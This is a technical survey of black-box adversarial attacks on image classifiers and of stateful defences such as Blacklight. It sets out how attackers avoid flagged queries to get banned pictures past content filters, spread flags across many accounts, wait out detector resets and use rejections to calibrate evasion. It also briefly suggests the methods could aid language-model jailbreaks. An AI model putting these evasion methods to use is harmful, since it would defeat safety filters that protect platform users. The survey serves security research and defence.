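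On six ImageNet networks, under the same bound of 0.05, the better version of ADBA succeeded on more than 99% of images. Its median number of queries ranged from 115 (VGG-19) to 273 (ResNet-50), less than half the median for RayS on each network. About 90% of its attacks succeeded within 1,000 queries.

More recent work has focused on choosing a better starting direction for the search. Liu and colleagues choose it from the image's frequency statistics, which takes no queries. The median L∞ distance to the boundary was 0.069 along their starting direction, compared with 0.533 along the all-ones direction in RayS, so many attacks begin almost within the 0.05 bound. Other researchers use gradients from surrogate models, as in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025). *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient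 Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the search with or without a surrogate and reports better query efficiency than 13 earlier methods.

Targeted attacks still need many more queries. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker one picture from the target category and uses it to generate candidate directions, testing each with a single query. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 40.2% of images within 5,000 queries, even with an allowed L∞ change of 0.2, four times the usual bound. RayS, which cannot aim at a category, succeeded on none. With 30 pictures from the target category instead of one, GuidedRay's success rate rose to 77.4%.

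### Why the counts are hard to compare

There are at least three published query counts for the Boundary Attack on ImageNet: 1.2 million to converge, over 100,000 to find small changes reliably, and 4,555 to reach a median L2 distance of 10. The last figure comes from Debenedetti and colleagues, who ran several attacks on ResNet-50 until the median change shrank to a fixed size.

| Attack | Change to reach | Median queries |
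|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 distance of 10 | 9,731 |
| Boundary Attack | L2 distance of 10 | 4,555 |
| Sign-OPT | L2 distance of 10 | 2,873 |
| HopSkipJump | L2 distance of 10 | 1,752 |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ distance of 8/255 | 3,591 |
| RayS | L∞ distance of 8/255 | 328 |

At this fairly loose target, HopSkipJump improves on the Boundary Attack by a factor of only 2.6, so the reductions of up to three orders of magnitude don't hold in general. HopSkipJump also took twice as many queries to reach the L∞ target as the L2 target, although changing every colour value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 12, which is close to the L2 target.

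The attacker's goal can matter even more. In tests by Chen and colleagues, HopSkipJump's images were further from the originals after 20,000 queries when the attack had to produce a chosen label than after 1,000 queries when any wrong label would do. The number of categories also matters in targeted attacks. Under one bound on the size of the change and a limit of 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of images with 10 categories and 30.4% with 100. Query counts can differ even for the same attack on the same type of network. RayS needed a median of 296 queries on ResNet-50 in its original paper and 721 when Wang and colleagues reran it, probably because they used newer weights.

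A defender needs to check the perturbation bound, the norm, the attack's goal and the success rate before using a paper's query count to set a query limit.

### What hiding the scores achieves

On ResNet-50, with an L∞ bound of 0.05, Square Attack averaged 73 queries with scores, and RayS averaged 574 without them, about eight times as many. That is still few enough that Clarifai's free allowance of 2,500 queries in 2018 would have covered four such attacks. Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests per minute in 2019, so one attack would have taken about 20 seconds.

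With a larger query budget, hiding the scores gives almost no advantage. Chen and Gu gave RayS up to 40,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples. RayS reduced the network's accuracy from 87.4% to 54.0%, and a standard white-box attack reduced it to 50.6%. Most of the remaining protection came from the training, and keeping the weights and scores secret added only 3.4 percentage points. Like Square Attack, RayS also exposes defenses that only mislead gradient-based methods. On one such network, RayS reduced accuracy to 44.5%, while the same white-box attack reduced it only to 70.4%.

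Commercial services are harder to attack than these experiments suggest, partly because they accept only ordinary 8-bit images. The smallest possible change to a colour value is then 1/255, which is much too coarse for the binary searches that laboratory attacks use. Debenedetti and colleagues tested RayS with steps of 1/255 on 200 pictures against a commercial detector of sexual images. The attack reached a median change of 32/255, which is visible but leaves the content recognisable, so it may be good enough for an attacker who wants to get a banned picture past a filter.

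Chen and colleagues point out that all these attacks have to query near the decision boundary, which a defender could exploit. They suggest limiting queries there, or widening the boundary by adding an "unknown" label for uncertain inputs. An attacker who works near the boundary also keeps landing on the wrong side of it, and on a service that filters harmful content, the filter catches each of those queries.

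## When flagged queries cost more than others

Most attack papers count all queries alike, which makes sense when the attacker's only expense is a fixed price per query. But a content filter exists to catch bad uploads, and a user who keeps sending them can lose their account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore separately count flagged queries, which are those the system classifies as bad and may punish the user for sending.

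### The cost formula

They propose that attackers should minimise

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged is the number of flagged ones, c₀ is the base cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag. The base cost covers things like bandwidth and is usually tiny, since Facebook lets users put 1,000 photos in one album. A flag can bring a suspension or a blocked internet address, and an attacker who gets around these by buying more accounts has to pay for them. If c₀ is 1 and c_flagged is 1,000, an attack with 1,752 queries and 953 flags costs 1,752 + 953,000 = 954,752, and more than 99% of that comes from the flags.

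A query counts as flagged if the filter blocks it, whether or not the filter is right. A wrongly blocked puppy picture is flagged, and a successful adversarial example is not, however offensive its content. The attacker therefore collects flags while searching for an adversarial example, but not when submitting the successful one.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) had already measured attacks by how often a defense detects them before they succeed, because each detection forces the attacker to open a new account, which may require a phone number or a credit card. Debenedetti and colleagues apply a similar measure to the filter's ordinary decisions, so the defender doesn't need a separate attack detector.

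### How often existing attacks trigger flags

ImageNet has no banned categories, so the researchers treated each picture's original category as the banned one. The table shows flagged queries alongside the median totals given earlier for ResNet-50, where each attack had to reach an L2 distance of 10 or an L∞ distance of 8/255.

| Attack | Norm | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
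| OPT | L2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | L2 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | L∞ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Shares near 50% are expected because random steps from the decision boundary and the steps of a binary search both land on the flagged side about half the time. RayS has a higher share because most of the new directions it tests are worse, and the filter flags each of those tests. The better directions are often only slightly better, so most of the binary search that follows is also on the flagged side.

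Score-based attacks usually start from the banned picture, so the filter flags every query until the attack succeeds. Square Attack, which averaged 73 queries on ResNet-50 at a bound of 0.05, would draw about 72 flags. That is fewer than the table shows for RayS, though RayS had to meet a tighter bound. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that a security filter would return scores at all. Transfer attacks avoid flags during the search but succeed less often. If the attacker trains the surrogate model on the filter's answers, getting those answers requires submitting banned material.

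### Finding the boundary with one flag

The researchers' method for avoiding flags comes from a puzzle about dropping eggs. Someone with a single egg wants to find the highest floor from which it can fall without breaking. Starting halfway up would risk the only egg, so the safe method is to try the first floor, then the second, and so on until the egg breaks. In the attack, the misclassified image corresponds to the ground floor, the original picture to the top floor, and a flag to a broken egg.

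In the earlier blend of a dog picture (position 0) and a cat picture (position 1), the label changes at 0.30. Binary search located this boundary to within 1/64 in six queries. If the filter bans dogs, three of those queries would be flagged because they returned "dog". A line search that starts at the cat and moves towards the dog in steps of 1/64 needs 45 queries, but only the last is flagged. An attacker who accepts two flags can first take steps of 8/64 until the first flag, then go back one large step and continue in steps of 1/64 until the second.

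| Search | Queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 6 | 3 |
| Line search | 45 | 1 |
| Two-stage line search | 11 | 2 |

The difference between search methods grows with precision. For 1,000 possible positions, binary search takes about ten queries, half of them flagged. A line search takes up to 1,000 queries, one of them flagged, and a two-stage search takes up to about 63, two of them flagged.

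RayS can sometimes avoid even the single flag, because it only has to confirm that a new direction is better. The stealthy version stops its line search once the distance has fallen by 10%, which often happens before the search reaches the boundary.

HopSkipJump is harder to adapt because 93% of its queries are single yes/no checks around a boundary point, which a line search can't replace. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced its gradient estimate with the one from OPT, which relies on distance measurements. These measurements are inefficient when all queries count equally, but with line searches each one triggers at most about one flag. In theory, OPT's estimate requires far fewer flagged queries than Sign-OPT's, on the order of T²/d rather than T² × d for T steps in d dimensions. In the experiments, stealthy OPT triggered only 2.2 times fewer flags than Sign-OPT, so the theory is a poor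 predictor of results for attacks of practical length.

### Fewer flags, many more harmless queries

The stealthy attacks made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries than the original attacks. The next table shows how many harmless queries they needed on ImageNet to achieve this. The approximate numbers are calculated from the ratios that Debenedetti and colleagues report.

| Attack | Flagged queries | Harmless queries |
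|---|---|---|
| OPT | 4,975 | 4,756 |
| Stealthy OPT | 686 | about 1.7 million |
| HopSkipJump (L2) | 953 | 799 |
| Stealthy HopSkipJump (L2) | about 610 | about 1.1 million |
| RayS | 244 | 84 |
| Stealthy RayS | about 103 | about 290 |
| Stealthy RayS, two-stage search | about 138 | about 77 |

Stealthy RayS is a clear improvement, and its two-stage version needs fewer flagged queries and fewer harmless ones than the original. Across ImageNet, a dog detector and a detector of sexual images, stealthy RayS collected between 103 and 181 flags. Under the L2 norm, stealthy HopSkipJump avoids about 340 flags by sending more than a million extra harmless queries. Its two-stage version needs far fewer harmless queries but collects more flags than ordinary HopSkipJump. The researchers concluded that L2 attacks on real security systems may not be worthwhile.

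The commercial detector of sexual images rates each picture from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted ratings of 4 and 5 as flags. The original RayS sent 225 queries to reach the median change of 32/255, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The stealthy version sent 311, and the detector flagged 79. The detector's operator expects such pictures and charges the same for every query, so flags carried no actual penalty. The test measured how many flags an attacker would collect on a platform using this filter.

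### Attacks for any cost ratio

Stealthy attacks make sense only if an attacker loses almost nothing by making harmless queries. Debenedetti and colleagues looked at platforms' published rules to compare harmless queries with flagged ones. Meta restricted accounts for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. X allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers guessed meant five to ten. They estimated that an attacker loses 1,000 to 10,000 times as much from a flagged query as from a harmless one.

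The upper end looks too high for X. If an account can send 2,400 posts a day and collect ten flags in total, each flag in a one-day attack uses up as much of the account as 240 posts. The ratio reaches 1,000 after about four days and 10,000 only after about six weeks.

In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) designed attacks for any cost ratio between flagged and harmless queries. A harmless query costs 1 and a flagged query costs c*. Ordinary attacks correspond to c* = 1, and stealthy attacks correspond to an infinite c*.

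They first change the search for the boundary. Binary search divides the interval in half, while asymmetric search divides it in the ratio 1 : c*, with the test point near the misclassified end. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, the test is flagged with probability 1/(c* + 1). The expected cost from flags is then c*/(c* + 1), which equals the expected cost from harmless answers. Asymmetric search is the same as binary search when c* = 1 and becomes a line search when c* is very large.

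In the example with the dog and the cat, suppose c* = 10. Asymmetric search first tests about one eleventh of the way from the cat to the dog, then repeats this on the remaining interval. It finds the boundary in 12 queries, one of them flagged, at a total cost of 21. Binary search costs 33, the line search 54 and the two-stage search 29.

Salmani and colleagues prove that the expected cost of locating the boundary to within a fraction τ of the interval is at most of the order of

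c* × log(1/τ) / log(c* + 1)

compared with c* × log(1/τ) for binary search. With c* = 1,000 and τ = 0.001, binary search costs about 5,000 (ten queries, half of them flagged). Asymmetric search is then just a line search and costs about 1,500, for one flag and an average of 500 harmless queries. When Salmani and colleagues tested it on 100 images, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as asymmetric search.

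The second change matters more for HopSkipJump and similar attacks, which spend most of their queries estimating a gradient. About half of those queries are flagged because the random steps start on the boundary. Salmani and colleagues move the centre of the sampling a little further from the original picture, into the harmless region, so fewer steps cross back. With c* = 1,000, a query with a 50% chance of being flagged costs about 500 on average, and one with a 1% chance costs about 11, so the attacker can send about 45 times as many of the second kind for the same total cost.

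Each of these queries provides less information, because most of the answers are the same. To compensate, the attack gives the rare flagged answers more weight. If 90% of the answers are harmless, each harmless answer gets a weight of 0.1 and each flagged one gets 0.9. HopSkipJump already weights its answers in these proportions when it subtracts the average answer, so the new part is the deliberate move away from the boundary. The calculation of the best distance assumes that the boundary is locally flat, which may not hold for every model. The method also has an extra setting, which was tuned on 20 images.

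They applied these changes to HopSkipJump and three newer attacks. GeoDA treats the boundary as locally flat and estimates which way it faces, SurFree searches along circular arcs without estimating a gradient, and CGBA combines the two ideas. The table gives the median L2 distance on ViT-B/32, an ImageNet network, with c* = 1,000 and a total budget of 250,000.

| Attack | Ordinary version | Asymmetric version |
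|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 16.12 | 6.35 |
| HopSkipJump | 22.46 | 10.74 |
| GeoDA | 9.83 | 4.35 |
| CGBA | 9.67 | 5.61 |

The conference abstract of *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2026) reports an improvement of up to 40%. This is a reduction in the size of the change to the image, not in the attacker's costs, and the reductions in the table are somewhat larger. On ResNet-50, all four asymmetric attacks also beat stealthy HopSkipJump, even when only flagged queries were counted. Salmani and colleagues suggest that asymmetric search could improve jailbreaks of language models too, but note that text is harder to search because it can't change in arbitrarily small steps.

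### How many accounts an attack needs

Suppose a service bans an account at its tenth flag, and the attacker can open a new account and carry on from the same point. The number of accounts is then the number of flags divided by ten, rounded up. Now suppose the service also limits each account to 2,400 queries a day, and the attacker wants to finish within a day. The attacker needs

accounts = the larger of Q_flagged / 10 and Q_total / 2,400, rounded up

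The two numbers don't add up, because the same account can supply both ten flags and 2,400 queries. For the ImageNet attacks, this gives:

| Attack | Accounts without a rate limit | Accounts with a rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 498 | 498 |
| Boundary Attack | 385 | 385 |
| Sign-OPT | 153 | 153 |
| HopSkipJump (L2) | 96 | 96 |
| HopSkipJump (L∞) | 179 | 179 |
| RayS | 25 | 25 |
| Stealthy OPT | 69 | about 700 |
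| Stealthy HopSkipJump (L2) | 62 | about 470 |
| Stealthy RayS | 11 | 11 |

The rate limit makes both stealthy L2 attacks worse than the attacks they were meant to improve. In a simplified example from Salmani and colleagues, 100 flagged queries use up 10 accounts, while the million harmless queries that go with them use up about 400. An attacker could still run stealthy HopSkipJump with 62 accounts by spreading it over eight days.

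Stealthy RayS sends so few queries that the limit doesn't affect it. It would need a twelfth account only if the service allowed fewer than about 36 queries per account per day, and many honest users upload more than that.

Newer attacks can also use fewer accounts without a special search. In the tests by Salmani and colleagues, a budget of 250,000 allows about 500 ordinary queries. Half of them are flagged, which would use up 25 accounts. With that budget, ordinary CGBA reached a distance of 9.67, while HopSkipJump needed 96 accounts to reach 10, though on a different network.

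Debenedetti and colleagues did a similar calculation for the commercial detector. With seven flags per account, they found that stealthy RayS would need about 12 accounts and the original RayS about 25. Seven violations on Facebook led only to a one-day restriction, so an attacker willing to wait would need fewer accounts. With ten flags per account, the numbers are 8 and 18.

The defender can also ban accounts sooner. If the first flag triggered a ban, stealthy RayS would need 103 accounts instead of 11. But if the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures, an honest user would lose their account after 100 uploads on average, compared with 1,000 under the ten-flag rule. *Blacklight* objects to bans because they can hit honest users and because attackers with enough resources can continue through Sybil accounts (many accounts controlled by one actor). *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning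 Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) advises attackers to compare the number of queries an attack needs with the number each account can send before a ban.

Eykholt and colleagues argue that even a few hundred bad queries are plenty to alert a defender, just as a login page locks an account after a limited number of wrong passwords. This is a strong objection if all the flags come from one account. But if the 103 flags of stealthy RayS are spread over 11 accounts, each account gets nine or ten, and the defender has to connect the accounts to see the whole attack.

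Stealthy attacks also have a weakness that flag counts don't measure. A line search sends a long series of almost identical images, and a stateful defense could detect the series even if the filter flagged none of them. Debenedetti and colleagues left such defenses out of their definition of stealth.

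## Two detectors that watch for similar queries

Stateful defenses detect an attack by the similarity of its queries. The two best known differ in whose queries they compare. One, from 2019, keeps a separate history for each account and bans accounts whose queries are too similar. The other, Blacklight, compares each query with recent queries from all users and rejects it if it matches.

### A separate history for each account

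*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, by Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, describes a detector for services that return only labels. The detector saves each account's recent queries. For each new query, it computes the mean distance to the 50 most similar saved queries. If the mean is below a threshold, the service bans the account and the detector clears the account's history.

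A detector that compared images by ordinary L2 distance would be easy to evade, because even a small shift or rotation changes almost every pixel. Storing full copies of users' pictures would also take up space and create a privacy risk. The researchers therefore trained a similarity encoder, a small neural network that turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers. The detector stores these lists and measures the distances between them.

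The encoder learns from pairs of pictures. Some pairs contain an image and a slightly altered copy, and others contain two unrelated images. Training makes this quantity, the contrastive loss, as small as possible:

L = ‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the encodings of an image and its altered copy, e₃ and e₄ are the encodings of two unrelated images, and m is a margin, set to √10 (about 3.16). The first term pulls copies together, and the second pushes unrelated images apart until the distance between them is at least m. If the copies are 0.5 apart and the unrelated images 2 apart, the loss is 0.25 + (10 − 4) = 6.25. Once training moves the unrelated images 3.5 apart, the second term is zero and the loss falls to 0.25.

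The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they all arrived as queries in random order. Comparing each query with more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, which makes evasion harder, but the benefit levels off at about 50. A larger number would also delay detection, because the detector can't act until it has saved that many queries.

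They then ran two ordinary targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, with an L∞ bound of 0.05.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, labels only | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |

Both attacks triggered one detection per 51 queries. This is the highest rate the design allows, because the history must refill with 50 queries after each detection. The attacks still succeeded, since the detector only forces the attacker to keep opening accounts. An attacker who knew about the 50-query minimum could abandon each account after 50 queries and avoid detection entirely. The Boundary Attack would then take 295 accounts instead of 288.

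The number of accounts an attack needs therefore depends almost entirely on its number of queries, and later attacks need far fewer queries. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* reports that, without modification, Square Attack needed two accounts on average against this detector, SurFree three and HopSkipJump 21. These numbers include one account for finding out what kind of detector the service used.

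### Query blinding

Chen, Carlini and Wagner also designed query blinding, an adaptive attack on their own detector. The attacker wants to know the classifier's answer for an image x without sending x or anything close to earlier queries. A blinding function turns x into one or more altered images, and a revealing function works out the answer for x from the classifier's answers to those images. In the simplest version, the attacker brightens or rotates the image by a random amount and assumes that the label stays the same.

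The researchers tried eight such alterations, all of which they had used to train the encoder. They reduced NES from 50 queries per score estimate to 2, which made the attack harder to detect. The table shows brightness, the most successful simple alteration, and a trained alteration. The query and detection counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Queries | Detections |
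|---|---|---|---|
| NES, small brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| NES, large brightness changes | 43% | 24,500 | 481 |
| NES, auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Boundary Attack, brightness changes | 2% | 24,100 | 473 |
| Boundary Attack, auto-encoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 |

The detector still caught the attack once every 51 queries when the attacker changed the brightness of the images. Larger changes made the gradient estimates less accurate, so the attack needed more queries and triggered more detections. Much of the detector's resistance to brightness changes came from its encoder. When the researchers replaced the encoder with plain L2 distance, the large changes triggered 60 detections instead of 481.

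The auto-encoder is a neural network that redraws each image so that its versions are far apart in L2 distance but keep the same label. It reduced detections to one per 138 queries, but the attacker would still need 97 accounts to create one adversarial example.

The researchers also estimated how much time or money this attack would take from one account if the attacker somehow knew which queries would trigger a detection. If the service kept each query for 100 hours, the attacker could wait for the history to expire 97 times, which would take about 13 months. If the service kept the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker could push out the old ones with filler queries. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, this would cost about $1,500, compared with $20 on an undefended service.

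In practice, the attacker would have to learn from bans which queries the encoder treats as similar. The researchers expected this to take thousands of accounts, because each ban reveals only a few bits of information. They suggested delaying bans to reveal even less.

The detector is much weaker on a service that returns scores. To estimate the score of x, the attacker can query two points some distance away along the same random line and extrapolate back:

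score of x ≈ y₀ + (d/ε) × (y₀ − y₁)

where y₀ is the score at distance d from x and y₁ is the score slightly further out, at d + ε. If the score is 0.70 at a distance of 1 and 0.69 at a distance of 1.1, the estimate for x is 0.70 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.80. The two queries are close to each other but far from the pairs sent along other lines, and the detector reacts only to 50 close neighbours. In the researchers' tests, this method allowed the score-based version of NES to succeed against the detector.

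### One store for all accounts

*Blacklight* tested the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10. The detector caught less than 2% of attack queries, and between 78% and 100% of attacks succeeded when the attacker switched to a new account after each detection. According to the paper, the 2019 detector clears its history because searching a long one takes too much computation. Blacklight compares queries much faster, so it can keep one store of queries from all accounts.

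It first rounds the colour values into bins 50 wide, so 120 and 127, for example, become the same value. It then lays the values in a row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for ImageNet photographs). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so it has 3,053 overlapping runs.

Next, Blacklight uses a hash function to turn each run into a number that looks random. Identical runs always produce the same number, but changing one value in a run produces a completely different number. Blacklight adds a secret random value, the salt, so that attackers can't calculate the hashes themselves. It keeps only the 50 largest of the 3,053 hashes as the image's fingerprint. This amounts to a random sample of the runs, except that identical images always give the same sample.

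If the new fingerprint shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes with any stored fingerprint, the defense flags the query as too similar to an earlier one, which is called a collision.

A rough calculation shows why this catches NES. With its usual settings, NES changes each colour value by only about 0.2 on the 0-to-255 scale. If the values are spread evenly within their bins, about 0.4% of them cross into another bin. About 92% of the runs of 20 values then stay the same, so a NES query shares about 46 of its 50 hashes with the image it started from.

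Opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker, because Blacklight compares a query from a new account with everything the old accounts sent. The service also doesn't need to ban anyone. It rejects the colliding query, so an honest user loses only one answer to a false alarm.

The method is fast enough to run on every query. Searching 100,000 fingerprints takes a few milliseconds, and the time barely grows as more are stored. Comparing one ImageNet photograph with a million earlier ones pixel by pixel took 23 minutes. A million fingerprints take up about 2 GB.

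### Blacklight's results

The designers tested Blacklight on four datasets with targeted attacks of up to 100,000 queries. The table covers the two datasets used most often in this field. ECO is a score-based attack that doesn't estimate gradients.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: queries before detection | CIFAR-10: share of queries caught | ImageNet: queries before detection | ImageNet: share of queries caught |
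|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores | 2 | 98.4% | 3 | 97.6% |
| NES, labels only | 2 | 98.4% | 6 | 95.2% |
| ECO | 2 | 99.6% | 2 | 99.9% |
| HopSkipJump | 6 | 96.4% | 7 | 98.3% |
| Boundary Attack | 28 | 68.8% | 48 | 94.9% |

Most attacks triggered a detection within two to six queries. When the service rejected every collision, no attack succeeded on any of the four datasets.

Rejecting queries works only if the defense catches nearly all of an attack's queries, as the designers acknowledge, and in later tests Blacklight missed most queries from some attacks. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran attacks on an ImageNet network, and Blacklight caught 98% of the queries from NES and Square Attack but only 3% from the Boundary Attack and 5% from SurFree. They used the untargeted Boundary Attack, while the original tests used the targeted version, which may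 explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues still reported a 0% success rate for unmodified attacks, probably because such attacks cannot handle a rejected query.

The service periodically empties the store and changes the salt, for instance once a day. An attacker can exploit this by stopping at each rejection and continuing after the next reset. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump was the fastest attack to succeed this way, with 1,125 queries spread over 1,092 resets. With daily resets, it would take about three years at roughly one query a day. At the same rate, an attack that needed only 300 queries would take about ten months.

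### The near-copy assumption

Both detectors assume that an attacker who wants to alter one particular image has to send near-copies of it. The attacks of the time fit this assumption well. On ImageNet, their consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen photographs.

The near-copies come mainly from the small steps that the attacks take while searching. *Blacklight* presents them as a consequence of the perturbation bound, but the bound alone doesn't force queries to collide. At the bound of 0.05 used in its tests, each colour value can move by about 13 in either direction, so two valid adversarial versions of the same image can differ by about 25 in every value. About half of the values would then be in different bins, and hardly any run of 20 would match.

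Blacklight's designers considered an attacker who knows every setting except the salt and changes just enough pixels in each query to avoid a collision. Each query has to differ from all earlier ones, so the changes add up. On CIFAR-10, the changes exceeded the perturbation bound after 533 queries, or after 23 if the attacker allowed no matching hashes at all. The designers concluded that this evasion was impractical. That was reasonable for the two attacks they tried it on, which needed medians of 760 and 957 queries. But in tests by Li and colleagues, SurFree needed only 167 queries on average for an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, so it could finish within the 533-query limit if the extra changes didn't disrupt its search.

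The assumption also doesn't apply to an attacker who has no particular image in mind. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's classifier was 92% accurate, so someone who wanted any misclassified image could expect to find one by submitting about 13 unrelated images.

Neither detector can catch a transfer attack, so both papers suggest also training the classifier on adversarial examples made for several other networks. In the 2019 tests, this training cut the success rate of one transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but it nearly doubled the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures, from 7.8% to 14.6%.

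### False alarms among a million harmless queries

The detectors also rely on honest users rarely sending near-copies. This holds for unrelated photographs but not for video, where consecutive frames can be almost identical. The table applies measured false positive rates to a service that receives a million harmless queries a day.

| Detector and type of image | False positive rate | False alarms per day |
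|---|---|---|
| 2019 detector, CIFAR-10 training images | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Blacklight, three collections of colour photographs | 0.03–0.14% | 300–1,400 |
| Blacklight, about a million small images | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| Blacklight, the same images with a stricter threshold | 0.9% | 9,000 |
| Blacklight, video frames of faces | 31.68% | 316,800 |

The second and last rows come from Li and colleagues, and the third and fourth from *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. Even a small share of video would account for most of the false positives. If 5% of the million queries were video frames and the rest were ordinary images with a false positive rate of 0.2%, Blacklight would wrongly reject about 17,700 queries a day, nearly 16,000 of them video frames.

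Now suppose one attacker sends 1,000 queries on the same day. The 2019 detector would catch the attack about 20 times and raise 1,000 false alarms, so only one ban in 51 would hit the attacker. The number of false alarms would probably be lower, because an account with fewer than 50 saved queries can't trigger one. Blacklight would catch about 960 of the attacker's queries and wrongly reject about 2,000 others. Two thirds of its rejections would be mistakes, but each would affect only one query.

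False alarms also become more frequent as a shared store fills up, because each new image can collide with more stored images. A million images form about 500 billion pairs, so 2,000 false alarms imply a chance of about one in 250 million that a given pair collides. If that chance stays the same, a service with ten million queries between resets would have a hundred times as many pairs and about 200,000 false alarms, or 2% of all queries. With 100,000 queries between resets, it would have about 20. Frequent resets therefore reduce false alarms, but they also shorten the wait for an attacker who pauses after each rejection.

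*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes a 2026 test that mixed attacks with photographs and stills from fixed cameras. On average, 31% of the queries that Blacklight flagged on CIFAR-10 and 42% of those it flagged on ImageNet were harmless, and most of the harmless ones were camera stills. These percentages are shares of the flagged queries, so they can't be compared with the rates in the table, although the paper calls them false positive rates. Harmless queries would make up a larger share of the flags on a service where attacks are rarer than in this test.

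### Detecting more attacks means more false alarms

A defender can catch more attacks by accepting weaker matches. Blacklight caught only 40% of Boundary Attacks when attackers had a perturbation bound of 0.2, four times the usual one. Lowering the number of matching hashes required from 25 to 15 raised that to 95%, though detection of HopSkipJump attacks stayed at 40%. It also raised the false positive rate from 0% to 0.74%, or 7,400 false alarms per million harmless queries.

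Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tried to put a mathematical limit on what such detectors can achieve. Their simplest model has images with a single colour value. The detector rounds each value to the nearest whole number and flags a query if the result equals that of an earlier query. The attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation β. If the false positive rate is α, then

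detection rate ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(1/(2β))) × (1 − α)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. The first bracket is the probability that the noise exceeds half a bin, which is enough to move a value from the centre of its bin into the next one.

| Attacker's noise β | Highest detection rate at α = 0.1% | Highest detection rate at α = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95.5% | 95.9% |
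| 0.5 | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| 1 | 38.4% | 44.5% |

In this model, the attacker's noise matters much more than the defender's tolerance for false alarms. For images with d colour values, the published formula raises the first bracket to the power d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which makes this term practically zero and raises the formula's upper limit on the detection rate to almost 100%. The formula therefore sets no practical limit on detectors for actual images.

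A second theorem covers detectors that measure distances between encodings. It limits the detection rate to the probability that the attacker's noise is shorter than

R = (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − α)

where M is the average distance between two harmless images, and K_U and K_L are the most and the least that the encoder can stretch a distance. Since K_U is at least as large as K_L, R is never smaller than M. The limit therefore matters only when the noise is about as large as the difference between two unrelated pictures, and noise that strong would ruin most attacks.

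Hooda and colleagues provide better evidence for the trade-off. They tested Blacklight and PIHA, another detector based on hashes, with up to a million harmless images from each of two collections. At every noise level, catching more attack queries meant more false alarms, and stronger noise made the trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both detectors did poorly once the noise exceeded 0.01, which is about 2.5 on the 0-to-255 colour scale. The earlier rough calculation gives a similar result. At that noise level, only about 12% of the runs of 50 values in an ImageNet photograph stay the same, so a query shares about 6 hashes with the image it started from, far below Blacklight's limit of 25.

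Stronger noise also makes the attack less effective. In the same experiments, gradients estimated with more noise increased the classifier's error less. In tests by Blacklight's designers on CIFAR-10, adding noise of 0.01 to every query reduced the success rate of NES to 0%, HopSkipJump to 5% and the Boundary Attack to 45%. An attacker therefore has to find noise strong enough to avoid collisions but weak enough to leave a usable gradient. In 2023, an adaptive attack defeated both detectors by using their rejections to find that level.

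## The 2023 adaptive attack on similarity detectors

Blacklight rejects a query that is too similar to an earlier one, and the 2019 detector bans the account that sent it. Either way, the attacker learns that the query collided with an earlier one. In 2023, Feng, Hooda, Mangaokar and their co-workers showed that an attacker can use this information to measure the similarity limit and then keep queries just outside it. They published the work in two versions. The earlier version, *Investigating Stateful Defenses Against Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, applied the idea to NES and the Boundary Attack. The final version, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, extended it to six attacks and named it OARS, for oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling. The "oracle" is the detector, because its response to each query reveals whether that query collided.

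### Spreading the queries further apart

NES estimates a gradient from queries of the form x + σu, where u is a random direction and σ sets the spacing between each query and the image x. Blacklight's designers had tested NES with σ = 0.001. Feng and colleagues tried larger values. They attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet photographs with an L∞ bound of 0.05 and about 13,000 queries per image, and counted any wrong label as a success. The table shows the classifier's accuracy under attack with Blacklight in place, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

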